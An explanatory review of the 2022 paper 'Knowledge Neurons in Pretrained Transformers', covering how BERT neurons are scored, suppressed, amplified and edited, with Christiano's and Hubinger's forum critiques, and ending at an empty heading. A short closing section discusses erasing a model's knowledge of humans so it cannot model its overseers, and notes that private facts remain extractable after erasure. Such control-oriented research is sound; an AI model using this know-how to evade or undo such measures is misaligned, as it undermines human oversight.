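# "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" (Dai et al., 2022): Claims and Findings

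## What the paper claims and how it finds the neurons

A knowledge neuron is a unit inside a language model whose activity has an unusually large effect on whether the model produces a particular fact. The term comes from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), by Damai Dai, Li Dong, Yaru Hao, Zhifang Sui, Baobao Chang and Furu Wei of Peking University and Microsoft Research. They studied Google's language model BERT and concluded that it expresses a fact such as "Dublin is the capital of Ireland" through about four of its nearly 37,000 units. Setting the activity of those units to zero makes the right answer less probable, and doubling it makes the answer more probable. They also tried to change the facts BERT expresses by rewriting the weights attached to the units.

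Two claims are easy to confuse here. The first is that changing these neurons changes the answer. The second is that the link between Ireland and Dublin is stored in these neurons' weights, rather than spread over the model or worked out elsewhere and passed along. The neurons could influence the answer without storing the fact, just as a light switch controls a lamp without storing electricity. The paper's experiments measure what happens to the answer when the authors change the neurons or their weights, and how strongly different texts activate the neurons. Neither measurement shows by itself where the fact is stored, so the storage claim needs further argument.

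The wording of the claims became milder between versions. The first version went online in April 2021 with five authors (Baobao Chang joined the list later). A revision followed in March 2022, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) published the paper at its annual meeting in Dublin that May. In the first version, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) wrote that suppressing and amplifying the neurons "can control the expressions of the corresponding knowledge". They called the neurons "exclusive" to their facts and, in the discussion, "the neurons that store facts". In the published abstract, they present "preliminary studies", describe the neurons' activation as "positively correlated" with the expression of the facts, and "attempt" to edit facts. The wording softened only partly, since the first abstract already had "highly correlated" and the authors still end the published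 one by offering their results as a step towards understanding "the storage of knowledge within pretrained Transformers".

Readers noticed the gap early. One wrote a forum post titled *knowledge neurons in pretrained transformers*, which summarised the first version as showing neurons that store relational facts and called it probably the most exciting machine learning paper of the year so far. The poster later added an edit beginning "Maybe not" in response to another reader's sceptical comment.

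### BERT and its feed-forward layers

BERT learned from text by predicting hidden words. During training, a program hid some of the words in a sentence behind a mask marker, BERT gave every entry in its vocabulary a probability of being the hidden word, and the program adjusted BERT's weights to make the right word more probable. The trained model can predict missing words in any sentence. In a course exercise, *Knowledge Neuron Suppression*, students give it "Raymond is selling ___ sketches" and it predicts the missing word. A sentence like "The capital of Ireland is ___" tests BERT's factual knowledge in the same way.

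BERT is a transformer, which means a stack of near-identical layers. BERT-base-cased, the version in the paper, has 12. Each layer contains a self-attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network (FFN), which processes every position separately. The FFN takes the 768 numbers that represent a position, multiplies them by a first weight matrix to get 3,072 numbers, puts each of these through a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to 768. The 3,072 units in the middle are the neurons, and a neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given text. Leaving out bias terms,

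$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = f(xW_1)\,W_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i),$$

where $k_i$ is the $i$-th column of the first matrix $W_1$ and $v_i$ the $i$-th row of the second matrix $W_2$. Each neuron compares the incoming vector with its own $k_i$. The better the match, the more of its own $v_i$ it adds to the output. The row $v_i$ is the neuron's value slot.

In this form, the FFN resembles a memory with keys and values. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined what these memories contain. They sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model that predicts the next word, and found the 25 training passages that activated each key most. Graduate students identified at least one recognisable pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. The patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial (passages ending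 in the word "substitutes"), while those in the upper layers were more often based on meaning (passages about TV shows). The researchers also read each value $v_i$ directly as a prediction to see which word it favoured. In the upper layers, that word was the actual next word of the passage that most activated the corresponding key up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

That is decent evidence that FFN neurons detect patterns and that some of them make a fitting word more likely, but weaker evidence that they store facts. A "part of" relation or a passage ending in a range of times is a pattern rather than a fact, and nothing in the sample looks like an entry for Ireland. Geva and colleagues also found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 memories, and that in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differs from that of every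 memory in it. Taken at face value, these results suggest that facts come from many neurons at once.

Dai and colleagues adopted the key-value reading of the FFN and supported it by noting that the FFN's equation closely resembles the one for self-attention, which has explicit keys and values. The difference is that attention normalises its weights and the FFN does not. They then wrote, "we hypothesize that factual knowledge is stored in FFN memories". The paper therefore takes storage as a premise from work on a different model, before measuring anything in BERT. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the FFN as a knowledge retrieval module, though as "one interpretation".

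### The facts and the prompts

The paper defines a relational fact as a triple of head entity, relation and tail entity, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). A cloze prompt states the fact with the tail entity blanked out. Because a neuron might respond to the phrasing of a single prompt, the paper uses many paraphrases for each fact. These come from PARAREL, a dataset that *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner et al., 2021) introduced to check whether models give the same answer when a question is reworded.

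PARAREL extends LAMA, an older test of factual knowledge that *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) traces to the public database Wikidata. Elazar and colleagues started from LAMA's one template per relation, added correct paraphrases from an automatically generated collection, searched Wikipedia for further phrasings, and wrote the rest themselves. Two more experts then corrected the templates. PARAREL has 328 templates for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 per relation. Those for the relation "manufacturer" include "[X] is produced by [Y]", "[X] is a product of [Y]" and "[Y] and its product [X]".

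Dai and colleagues dropped the relations with fewer than four templates. That left 34 relations, with 27,738 facts and 253,448 prompts, about nine per fact.

BERT does not do especially well on these prompts. Elazar and colleagues tested BERT-base on the 31 relations that allow only one right answer, and made the task easier by limiting its choices to answers that occur for the relation. It was right 45.8% of the time on the original templates, and it gave the same answer to two paraphrases in 58.5% of pairs. It was right under every paraphrase for only 27.0% of facts. A method that looks for what a fact's paraphrases have in common inside BERT is therefore studying a model that often answers those paraphrases differently.

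### Scoring a neuron

For each prompt, the method gives every neuron an attribution score, which is meant to capture how much that neuron contributes to the probability of the correct answer. The technique is integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their version moves a model's input in a straight line from an uninformative baseline (a black image, say) to the real input and adds up the gradients on the way. Dai and colleagues move a neuron instead. Write $\bar w$ for the activation the neuron has when BERT reads the prompt normally, and $P(w)$ for the probability of the correct answer when one holds the neuron at the value $w$ and leaves everything else alone. Then

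$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ increases from 0 to 1, the neuron's activation goes from zero to its normal value, and the integral adds up the slope of the answer's probability as the activation changes.

The integral has a simple value. Substitute $u = \alpha \bar w$, so that $du = \bar w\, d\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \int_0^{\bar w} P'(u)\, du = P(\bar w) - P(0).$$

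$P(\bar w)$ is the probability BERT normally gives the correct answer, and $P(0)$ is the probability it gives when this one neuron is set to zero. The score, as printed, equals the drop in the answer's probability when that neuron alone is set to zero. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) describes this general property of the technique for inputs, where the summed gradients account for the difference between the predictions at the baseline and at the real input.

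A computer cannot evaluate the integral exactly, so the authors replace it with 20 steps:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{Attr}} = \frac{\bar w}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial P\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\bar w\right)}{\partial w}.$$

For most neurons this should be close. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, shifted randomly chosen neurons up and down by as much as 2 and recorded the probability of the correct answer. In BERT-base about 92% of the neurons behaved almost linearly, with a correlation of at least 0.95 between shift and response. On a straight line all 20 gradients are the same and the sum is exact. (They also compared integrated-gradient scores with the measured slopes and got a correlation of 0.736 in BERT-base. That comparison is no test of the equality above, since a slope leaves out how active the neuron was to begin with.)

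The formula treats one neuron at a time. BERT-base has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 of them, so 20 steps each makes 737,280 gradients per prompt and some 187 billion for the whole dataset. The README that Hunter-DDM published with the paper's code in *knowledge-neurons* describes a script that scores all the facts of a relation in one run, and it doesn't mention a computation this large. An independent replication, *knowledge neurons*, estimates that finding and testing the neurons on all of PARAREL takes "a day or so on a decent gpu". That would require over two million gradients a second, far more than one GPU can compute with BERT. If the program instead scales all the neurons of a layer together and reads every neuron's gradient from the same pass, it needs only 240 computations per prompt, or about 700 a second, which is feasible. The replication must therefore do something of this kind, and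 since Dai et al. ran their first version on a single GPU, they very probably did too.

Under joint scaling, the scores of all the neurons in a layer instead add up to the drop from zeroing the whole layer at the blank. Each neuron's score is its share of that drop, measured as all the layer's neurons are scaled up together. This share equals the drop from zeroing the neuron alone only if the effects of different neurons add. They do so approximately. When Zhao and colleagues shifted many random neurons at once, by up to 0.5, their linear predictions still correlated at 0.7 or better with the real change for 4,096 neurons, but the fit got worse as the number of neurons grew. The computed score is therefore probably close, but not equal, to the drop from zeroing the neuron alone.

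Either way, the score measures influence by definition. A neuron scores high because switching it off hurts the answer or, with joint scaling, because it has a large share in such an effect. When the authors later switch off the selected neurons and the answer suffers, that result largely follows from how they selected the neurons. Scoring neurons by the drop from switching each one off alone can also miss neurons that back each other up. If two neurons can each carry the answer, switching off either one changes nothing, so both score near zero no matter how much of the fact they hold between them.

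### From scores to knowledge neurons

With the scores in hand, the selection runs as follows.

1. For each prompt, find the highest score of any neuron and keep all neurons that score above 0.2 times that maximum.
2. Across all the paraphrases of the same fact, count how often each neuron made the cut.
3. Keep the neurons that made it in more than about 70% of the paraphrases. These are the fact's knowledge neurons.

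Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.50 on the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___", and the prompt has ten paraphrases. Neuron A has an activation of 2, and the probability rises by 0.05 for every unit of activation, so its score is 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. This is the highest score, so the cut-off for this prompt is 0.02.

| Neuron (invented) | Probability of "Dublin" with this neuron at zero | Score | Above 0.02? | Paraphrases in which it makes the cut |
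|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | yes | 9 of 10 |
| B | 0.47 | 0.03 | yes | 4 of 10 |
| C | 0.485 | 0.015 | no | 8 of 10 |
| D | 0.46 | 0.04 | yes | 6 of 10 |
| E | 0.53 | −0.03 | no | 0 of 10 |

At a sharing threshold of 70%, the knowledge neurons are A and C. C qualifies even though it failed on this prompt. B does not qualify and probably responds to certain phrasings. E works against the answer, and the method never picks such neurons, however strong their effect. At a 50% threshold, D also qualifies.

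Dai and colleagues reason that paraphrases of a fact differ in grammar and vocabulary but share the fact, so the filter should remove neurons that respond to grammar or vocabulary and keep neurons for the fact. The reasoning about grammar and vocabulary holds up, but paraphrases share more than the fact. They all contain the word "Ireland", they all ask for a capital, and the formula scores them all by the probability of the same word, "Dublin". A neuron that raises the probability of "Dublin" in any context, or of city names in general, can pass the filter as easily as one that links Dublin to Ireland. The first version contains what looks like an example, neuron 1,122 of layer 10, which is listed both for Baku as the capital of Azerbaijan and for Vienna as the birthplace of the composer Kurt Schwertsik.

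The steps also don't check whether BERT gets the fact right. The score uses the probability of the correct answer, however small, and the cut-off is relative to the highest-scoring neuron on the same prompt. That neuron therefore passes whenever its score is positive, even if BERT never learned the fact. BERT-base often gets PARAREL prompts wrong, so this must affect many of the 27,738 facts.

### How many neurons, and where

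The search found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, most of them in BERT's top layers. The first version lists neurons for three example facts, and all twelve entries are also in the top layers, 8 to 11.

The neurons' position in the upper layers fits the key-value picture, since Geva and colleagues found meaningful patterns and predictive values mainly there, but it fits a more ordinary explanation about as well. A late neuron's output passes through few further layers before BERT turns the running sum into word probabilities, so the neuron can raise the probability of "Dublin" directly, whether it stores the association with Ireland or receives it from earlier layers. The search also covered only FFN neurons at the position of the blank, leaving out the attention weights and the FFNs at the position of the word "Ireland". If BERT retrieves the capital there and attention then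 carries it to the blank, the method would find only the neurons that receive it.

The small number of neurons also needs careful interpretation, because Dai et al. adjusted the sharing threshold to get it. They started at 70% and moved the threshold up or down until the average number of neurons fell between 2 and 5, which gave an average of 4.13. In the first version of the paper, which used a cut-off of 0.3 times the maximum, a fixed sharing threshold of 50% and a sample of 50 facts per relation, the average was 5.99.

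BERT may have no natural cut-off between a fact's knowledge neurons and the rest. When Zhao and colleagues ranked neurons by how steeply each one changes the answer's probability, the cumulative total grew steadily until they had included every neuron, with no small group accounting for most of it. Attribution scores could be more concentrated, because slopes ignore how active each neuron is. Still, a few of the 36,864 candidates repeatedly clear the threshold across differently worded prompts for the same fact, which is unlikely to happen by chance and which tuning the threshold could not produce by itself. The number of these neurons, about four rather than fifteen or forty, depends a good deal on where Dai et al. set the threshold.

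## Suppressing and amplifying the neurons

In the paper's central experiment, Dai and colleagues gave BERT prompts for a fact and either suppressed that fact's knowledge neurons by setting their activations to zero or amplified them by doubling their activations. In the published version, suppression lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and amplification raised it by 31.17% on average.

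These are relative changes. If BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.50, a fall of 29.03% leaves it at about 0.355, and a rise of 31.17% takes it to about 0.656. At 0.355, "Dublin" may well still be BERT's top answer. If "Dublin" had started at 0.30 and "Cork" at 0.28, the same relative fall would have made "Cork" the top answer. The paper doesn't report how often the top answer changed, so readers can't tell from the 29% figure how many facts BERT stopped getting right.

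The paper reports an "average change ratio", which could mean the average of each fact's percentage change or the percentage change in the average probability. With the first method, an answer whose probability falls from 0.0010 to 0.0007 counts about as much as one whose probability falls from 0.50 to 0.35. The search included many facts that BERT gets wrong, so many of the answers may have started with very low probabilities.

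The 2021 version reports larger effects and a different control.

| Average change in the correct answer's probability | 2021 version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons per fact | 5.99 | 4.13 |
| Suppressing the fact's neurons | −37.03% | −29.03% |
| Amplifying the fact's neurons | +46.42% | +31.17% |
| Same changes, measured on an unrelated fact | −0.39% and −0.15% | no figure |
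| Suppressing and amplifying highly active neurons instead | no figure | −1.47% and −1.27% |

Much of the difference in the size of the effect between the two versions of the paper probably comes from the number of neurons, because the effect per neuron was similar. Suppression removed about 6% of the answer's probability per neuron in the 2021 version and about 7% in the published version.

The change of control matters more. The 2021 version suppressed one fact's neurons and looked at the answer to an unrelated fact, which tests whether the damage spreads. The published version instead picked neurons by raw activation and checked whether changing them affected the answer. This tests the selection method, but the attribution score was almost certain to do better, because the control keeps the activation from the score's formula and drops the slope, the only part that depends on the answer.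 A neuron can be highly active on nearly every English sentence without making "Dublin" any more likely.

### What the selection already guarantees

The search selected neurons by how much switching them off lowers the answer's probability, so suppressing them was bound to lower it. Dai and colleagues recognised a similar problem when they measured which texts activate the neurons. They had found the neurons using PARAREL prompts, so they thought it "somewhat unfair" to use those prompts for this measurement and collected new sentences from the web. They describe no such precaution for suppression and amplification.

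Selecting neurons this way doesn't guarantee a large effect, though. The cut-off is relative, so if thousands of neurons each contributed a little, the top four would still qualify, but zeroing them would barely matter. In BERT, zeroing about one neuron in 9,000 lowers the probability of the correct answer by nearly a third. This shows that influence over an answer is spread unevenly across the model's neurons, which would be true even if the selected neurons only passed on a result from earlier layers.

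### The objections on the forum

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote the enthusiastic forum post about the first version. Hubinger added "Maybe not" in response to a sceptical comment from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano accepted that interfering with about six neurons can disrupt the retrieval of a fact, but doubted most of what the authors inferred from that.

Christiano first argued that suppression removed only roughly 40% of the answer's probability, so BERT evidently retained a lot of information about these facts. He added that even a complete loss wouldn't show where the knowledge is stored, because a working model can be fragile. Hubinger replied that finding "the first ~40%" of where a fact is stored would still be progress, though he said the paper had not necessarily done so.

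The caution was needed because the share of probability lost doesn't measure how much of a fact the neurons store. If an answer depends on two parts of the model working together, removing either one could lower its probability by 80%, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. The loss could also understate the neurons' role if other neurons make up for the missing ones. So the surviving 60% doesn't show that 60% of the fact is stored elsewhere, but it does rule out the simplest picture, in which BERT can get the answer only from the selected neurons.

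Christiano also doubted that the neurons affect only their own fact. The 2021 paper described a 0.39% fall on unrelated facts as almost no change, but Christiano thought this was large for so few neurons. BERT is trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them, and he argued that this should make it robust to losing 10% of its neurons. Extrapolated to 10%, the damage would cut the right answer's probability 50-fold. Hubinger conceded the point.

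The objection is weaker than both of them thought. Ten per cent of BERT's FFN neurons is about 615 sets of six, and multiplying by 0.9961 that many times gives an 11-fold reduction rather than a 50-fold one. More importantly, BERT's dropout applies to the output of each FFN and not to the 3,072 neurons inside it, so BERT was never trained with those neurons missing. Judging whether 0.39% is large would require knowing the effect of suppressing six random neurons, which neither version reports. The figure does show that a fact's neurons affected their own fact about 95 times as much as an unrelated one.

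The third objection concerns amplification. Christiano argued that turning up any neurons that "just happened to have a big gradient" on those prompts should raise the answer's probability. He thought such a large increase was somewhat less likely if BERT were really looking facts up.

The numbers support the first half of this. Suppose the neurons push up the log-odds of the answer, $\log \frac{P}{1-P}$, in proportion to their activation. Setting them to zero then takes away some amount $\delta$, and doubling them adds the same $\delta$. For an answer that starts at 0.50, the fall and the rise are equal, so a fall of 29.03% goes with a rise of 29.03%. For an answer that starts close to zero, the probability itself is multiplied by $e^{-\delta}$ or $e^{\delta}$, and

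$$e^{-\delta} = 1 - 0.2903 = 0.7097 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e^{\delta} = \frac{1}{0.7097} \approx 1.41,$$

a rise of 41%. The published rise of 31.17% lies between the two. The same calculation for the 2021 version predicts a rise of between 37% and 59%, and the reported one was 46.42%. (Answers that start above 0.50 would rise by less, so this is a rough check on averages and no more.) Once one knows the effect of suppression, amplification adds hardly any information.

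The second half of the objection seems too strong. In the key-value picture, doubling the activation of a neuron whose value slot favours "Dublin" should also make "Dublin" more probable. Both accounts predict this result, so it isn't evidence against storage either.

Christiano also said that the attribution method probably matters little, because a direct search for neurons whose removal hurts the answer would do as well or better. This fits the mathematics of the score, which is close to such a search. He saw no obvious reason for a network to give individual facts their own neurons, which would be a very inefficient use of them. Hubinger was also surprised that single neurons worked, rather than combinations of them, but took this as a sign that the effect is real.

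Another reader in the thread cited *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), which found that many BERT neurons appear to encode one coherent concept on one dataset and a completely different one on another. The reader thought the most plausible possibility was that knowledge neurons are more specialised than average. The second most plausible was that PARAREL's sentences help pick out specialised neurons because they isolate one relation at a time.

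### Do the neurons belong to one fact?

The 2021 claim that knowledge neurons are exclusive to their facts cannot hold over the full dataset. The search assigns an average of 4.13 neurons to each of 27,738 facts, or about 114,600 assignments in total, but BERT-base has only 36,864 FFN neurons. Even if all of them were knowledge neurons, each would be assigned to about three facts on average. The 2021 experiments used only 50 facts per relation, so this problem could not appear in them.

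In the published version, two facts with the same relation share 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while two facts with different relations share 0.09. Within a relation, a fact typically shares 30% of its neurons with any other fact. Sharing across relations is rare, but still about 200 times more common than if the search picked neurons at random.

These overlaps give a rough estimate of how far the effects of suppression should spread. If every neuron matters equally to every fact that uses it, suppressing one fact's neurons should lower the probability of a fact with a different relation by about 0.6%. That is close to the 0.39% in the 2021 version, although its thresholds were different. The probability of a fact with the same relation should fall by 8% to 9%, but neither version reports this same-relation comparison for suppression. One could test whether a neuron is about Dublin or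 about capitals in general by suppressing Ireland's neurons and checking BERT's prediction for the capital of Azerbaijan.

The lists of neurons hint at what would happen. For Ireland's capital, the published paper lists two neurons, number 2,141 in layer 9 and number 1,122 in layer 10. The 2021 version lists four for Azerbaijan's capital, including both of Ireland's. However, the 2021 version required a higher score on each prompt but agreement among fewer paraphrases. Azerbaijan's list might therefore look different under the published settings, and a neuron specific to Dublin could have narrowly missed the threshold for Ireland.

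Still, the overlap is a problem for the storage claim. A neuron adds the same value slot to the output whether the prompt is about Ireland or Azerbaijan, and only the amount varies. Two neurons that are active for both countries therefore push BERT's output in much the same direction both times, perhaps towards the names of capital cities. Something else must make the answer "Dublin" in one case and "Baku" in the other. Suppressing the two neurons would still lower the probability of "Dublin", and the attribution method would correctly identify them as important.

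For other relations, the average overlap of 1.23 neurons could have a different explanation. Facts with the same relation often have the same answer. For example, many countries have English as an official language. Two such facts could share a neuron because it favours the word "English", even if it has nothing to do with official languages. The overlap figures don't separate neurons like this from those tied to the relation.

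### Which texts activate the neurons

The remaining evidence comes from an unmodified BERT. Dai and colleagues used Bing to collect sentences from the web into a dataset called BINGREL, to see whether the neurons respond to a fact outside PARAREL's templates. In the 2021 set-up, they gathered ten sentences per fact that mention both the head and the tail entity (such as Ireland and Dublin) and masked the tail entity. They took ten more that mention only the head entity and masked a random word in each. They drew a final ten at random from the whole collection. They then measured how active the fact's neurons were at the masked position.

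| Sentences | Average activation, 2021 | Average activation, published |
|---|---|---|
| Head and tail entity, with the tail masked | 0.451 | 0.485 |
| Head entity only | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| Random | −0.018 | −0.018 |

So the neurons respond to sentences that weren't used to select them, which the suppression test doesn't show. A mask replaces the word "Dublin" in BERT's input, so the neurons must be responding to the rest of the sentence.

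But the groups also differ in what is masked, since only the first hides the fact's tail entity. In a sentence that mentions only Ireland, the hidden word might be "the" or "green", and a neuron that helps BERT predict a city wouldn't be expected to activate. The low activation on those sentences therefore shows that the word "Ireland" is not enough to activate the neurons, but not that they need the particular link between Ireland and Dublin. The random sentences in the 2021 version are a slightly better control, since some of them must have had another fact's tail entity masked. That makes it unlikely that the neurons respond to every masked entity, but most of those other facts would have had a different relation, so the neurons could still respond to any fact with the same relation.

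The example sentences narrow things down further. For each of a few facts, the authors ranked the sentences that mention both entities by how strongly they activated the neurons. The two at the top for Ireland both describe Dublin as the capital and largest city, while the two at the bottom recommend it to visitors. For Azerbaijan, "Baku is the capital and largest city of Azerbaijan" reached 9.40, and "Time for sunrise in Baku – Azerbaijan" only 0.54. (The paper calls these values averages, but they look more like sums over a fact's neurons. BERT's non-linear function never goes below about −0.17, and the 2021 table contains values of −0.31 and −0.50.)

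Christiano found the ranking unsurprising. The search had selected neurons that respond to Azerbaijan, Baku and "capital" together, so sentences without the word "capital" should activate them less, whatever the neurons are doing. The neurons for the composer Kurt Schwertsik's birthplace provide better evidence. A sentence saying that Schwertsik was born in Vienna in 1935 scored 4.96, and one saying that Schwertsik studied at the Vienna Academy of Music scored −0.31. Both sentences are about the same person and have "Vienna" masked, but the neurons barely activate on the second. This suggests that they need wording that expresses the relation and don't simply respond whenever the masked word is a city name, or "Vienna" in particular.

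A neuron can respond to a relation without storing a fact. A neuron that activates whenever a sentence relates a country to its capital would produce the whole ranking for Ireland, and the same ranking for Azerbaijan. Distinguishing it from a neuron specific to Dublin would require measuring Ireland's neurons on sentences that state the capitals of other countries. The web test has no such group of sentences, and Ireland shares two neurons with Azerbaijan, which suggests that Ireland's neurons would respond to them.

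## Changing and erasing facts through the neurons

Suppressing neurons can only weaken an answer. Dai and colleagues also tried to replace an answer with a different one by rewriting the neurons' weights. This is a harder test, because random damage to a model would almost never produce a particular new word.

### Updating a fact

Suppose the aim is to make BERT name Madrid as the capital of Ireland.

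1. Find the knowledge neurons for (Ireland, capital, Dublin).
2. Keep only the neurons that fewer than 10% of the facts with the same relation share, so that the edit does less harm to other capitals.
3. In the value slot of each remaining neuron, subtract the embedding of "Dublin" and add eight times the embedding of "Madrid".

An embedding is the list of 768 numbers that represents a word inside BERT. With $t$ for the old answer's embedding and $t'$ for the new one's, the third step is

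$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - t + 8t'.$$

BERT uses the same embeddings at its output, where it scores each word by comparing the word's embedding with a vector it computes for the blank. Adding the embedding of "Madrid" to the running sum therefore tends to raise the score of "Madrid". A neuron multiplies its value slot by its activation $m_i$, so editing one neuron changes the FFN's output by $m_i(8t' - t)$. If four edited neurons each have an activation of 1, the edits add 32 copies of the embedding of "Madrid" and subtract 4 of "Dublin", but if the neurons are inactive, the edits change almost nothing.

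Two facts with the same relation share on average 1.23 of their roughly four neurons, so the filter in the second step must remove about one neuron per fact or more. The edited neurons are therefore more specific than knowledge neurons in general.

Dai and colleagues tested the edit on 340 facts that BERT already predicted correctly, ten for each relation. They chose each new answer at random from entities of the same type, such as another city for a city. For comparison, they made the same edit to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

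| Result of the edit | Knowledge neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's prediction changed | 48.5% | 4.7% |
| The new answer became the top prediction | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Rise in perplexity, same relation | 8.4 | 10.1 |
| Rise in perplexity, other relations | 7.2 | 4.3 |

The edit left the old answer in place about half the time, and in another 14% of cases BERT produced a word that was neither the old answer nor the new one. The edit produced the new answer a third of the time, which is still a real effect because that answer was chosen at random and BERT picks from tens of thousands of words.

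The last two rows show side effects, measured by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. For a single blank, perplexity is one divided by the probability of the right word, so a perplexity of 100 corresponds to a probability of 1%. Dai et al. conclude that the edit has "little negative influence on other knowledge predictions". Judging by the paper's erasure experiment, BERT's normal perplexity for other relations is between 120 and 144, so a rise of 7.2 is about 5% or 6%, which is small but comes from changing only one fact.

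The same-relation figure is harder to judge because the normal perplexity of single relations ranges from 28 to 2,279 in the erasure experiment. A rise of 8.4 is 30% of the lowest value and less than half a percent of the highest. An average could also hide serious damage to a few facts. For example, after the edit to Ireland, BERT might name Madrid as the capital of Azerbaijan too, and readers couldn't tell from the table.

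### The objections to the first version

On the forum, Christiano found the evidence for editing weaker than the rest. The 2021 version presented three examples and no figures, and he guessed that the authors had tried the edit more widely and found it brittle. He also noticed that in every example the edit turned a wrong answer into the right one, which is easier because BERT likely already gave the right answer a fair amount of probability.

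The published experiment deals with both points. It covers 340 facts, starts from answers BERT gets right and replaces them with random ones.

He also objected that adding the new answer's embedding and subtracting the old one's should favour the new answer at any layer. If so, making this change to the weights of any active neuron should work too, if only "in a super crude way", whatever the value slots contained beforehand.

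The comparison with random neurons in the published version doesn't settle this, because those neurons may be inactive. An inactive neuron's output in BERT is close to zero and usually slightly negative, so the edit would do nothing or push slightly away from the new answer. Not all of the random neurons can have been inactive everywhere, since editing them raised perplexity. But they also come from all over the model, whereas most knowledge neurons are in the top layers, close to the output. The 0% success rate is about what we would expect from such neurons if Christiano's account is right.

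A fairer control would use neurons in the same layers that are active on the fact's prompts but have low attribution scores. The highly active neurons from the suppression experiment are close to such a control. Suppressing them barely affected the answer, but in an edit the experimenter supplies the answer, so a neuron might only need to be active for the edit to work.

Those highly active neurons would still be a poor choice for editing. In Dai and colleagues' web sentences, their average activation was 2.472 when the sentence mentioned both of the fact's entities, 2.312 when it mentioned only the head entity, and 2.244 for random sentences. Writing "Madrid" into their value slots would therefore push BERT towards "Madrid" on nearly any input. Knowledge neurons are much more selective, since only sentences mentioning both entities activated them noticeably.

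The neurons' selectivity could explain why the edit works without disrupting everything else. The edit requires a neuron whose key matches the right prompts, but the value slot doesn't have to contain "Dublin", because the eight added copies of the new embedding can outweigh whatever was there. Successful updates are therefore decent evidence that BERT has neurons that respond to fairly specific factual prompts, but very weak evidence that their value slots held the old answers.

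### Erasing a relation

In the second experiment, Dai and colleagues tried to remove whole relations. They chose four that often involve personal information: place of birth, citizenship, occupation and work location. For each relation, they found the knowledge neurons of all its facts, took the 20 neurons that occurred most often and set their value slots to zero.

Erasure permanently suppresses a neuron, because a neuron with an empty value slot adds nothing to the output however active it is. The neurons selected for erasure are shared by many facts, unlike those selected for updates, which few facts share.

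| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 (+106.6%) | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 (+36.7%) | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 (+128.2%) | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 | 140 (+141.2%) | +10.1% |

The damage is clearly concentrated on the chosen relation. Twenty neurons are about one in 1,800, and removing them more than doubled the perplexity of three relations while mostly having little effect on other relations. Erasing citizenship or occupation also raised perplexity on other relations slightly less than updating a single fact did, so adding eight embeddings seems to be the cruder operation. The paper reports no result for erasing 20 random neurons, but the small changes on other relations make general fragility an unlikely explanation.

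"Erasing" overstates the result, however. Christiano couldn't tell whether the perplexities in the first version covered only the hidden word or the whole sentence. The wide spread in the published table suggests they covered only the hidden word. If so, the typical probability of the right answer fell from 3.6% to 2.6% for citizenship and from 1.7% to 0.7% for work location. Even after the erasure, BERT predicted work locations far better than it had predicted birthplaces before any erasure.

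Even before erasure, BERT assigned little probability to the correct birthplace or occupation. Its perplexity was 1,450 for birthplaces and 2,279 for occupations, which correspond to probabilities of 0.07% and 0.04%. The 2021 version of the paper measured accuracy instead, and BERT got 2.62% of birthplaces and 1.09% of occupations right before erasure. Hubinger's post described the 2021 result as a loss of 40% to 60% of the relational knowledge. For birthplaces, losing half means going from about 26 right answers in a thousand to 13.

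The rise in perplexity also doesn't show whether BERT lost individual facts. A neuron shared by many birthplace facts might just make place names in general more probable. Zeroing its value slot would then make every city less probable, which would raise perplexity even if the correct city still ranked above the others.

The fall in accuracy in the 2021 version is better evidence on this point, since it means that right answers were no longer BERT's top predictions. But that experiment added the embedding of BERT's marker for unknown words to the value slots instead of setting them to zero, and Christiano suspected that this in itself did a lot of damage. The published version sets the slots to zero but reports only perplexity, so neither version shows whether zeroing alone makes BERT forget particular facts.

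### Could erasure make models safer?

Hubinger thought erasure had the most concrete use in AI safety, provided it could scale up to remove all the relevant knowledge. In "microscope AI", a proposal to build a model that people study and learn from instead of letting it act, developers might remove the model's knowledge of human beings so that it couldn't model the people studying it. They might also remove an agent's ability to model the future, which would keep it focused on the short term.

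Another reader of the post doubted this for two reasons. Developers would need an exhaustive list of what the model must not know, including things as broad as human manipulation, and the reader called this requirement a likely deal-breaker. They would also need to delete that knowledge without breaking the rest of the network, and the reader didn't think a result about structured facts was much evidence that they could.

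The erasure reported in the paper was also incomplete, even for facts with one-word answers. The right answer kept between 41% (work location) and 73% (citizenship) of its typical probability, so someone could still extract private information wherever the right answer remained more probable than the alternatives.

### Editing after 2022

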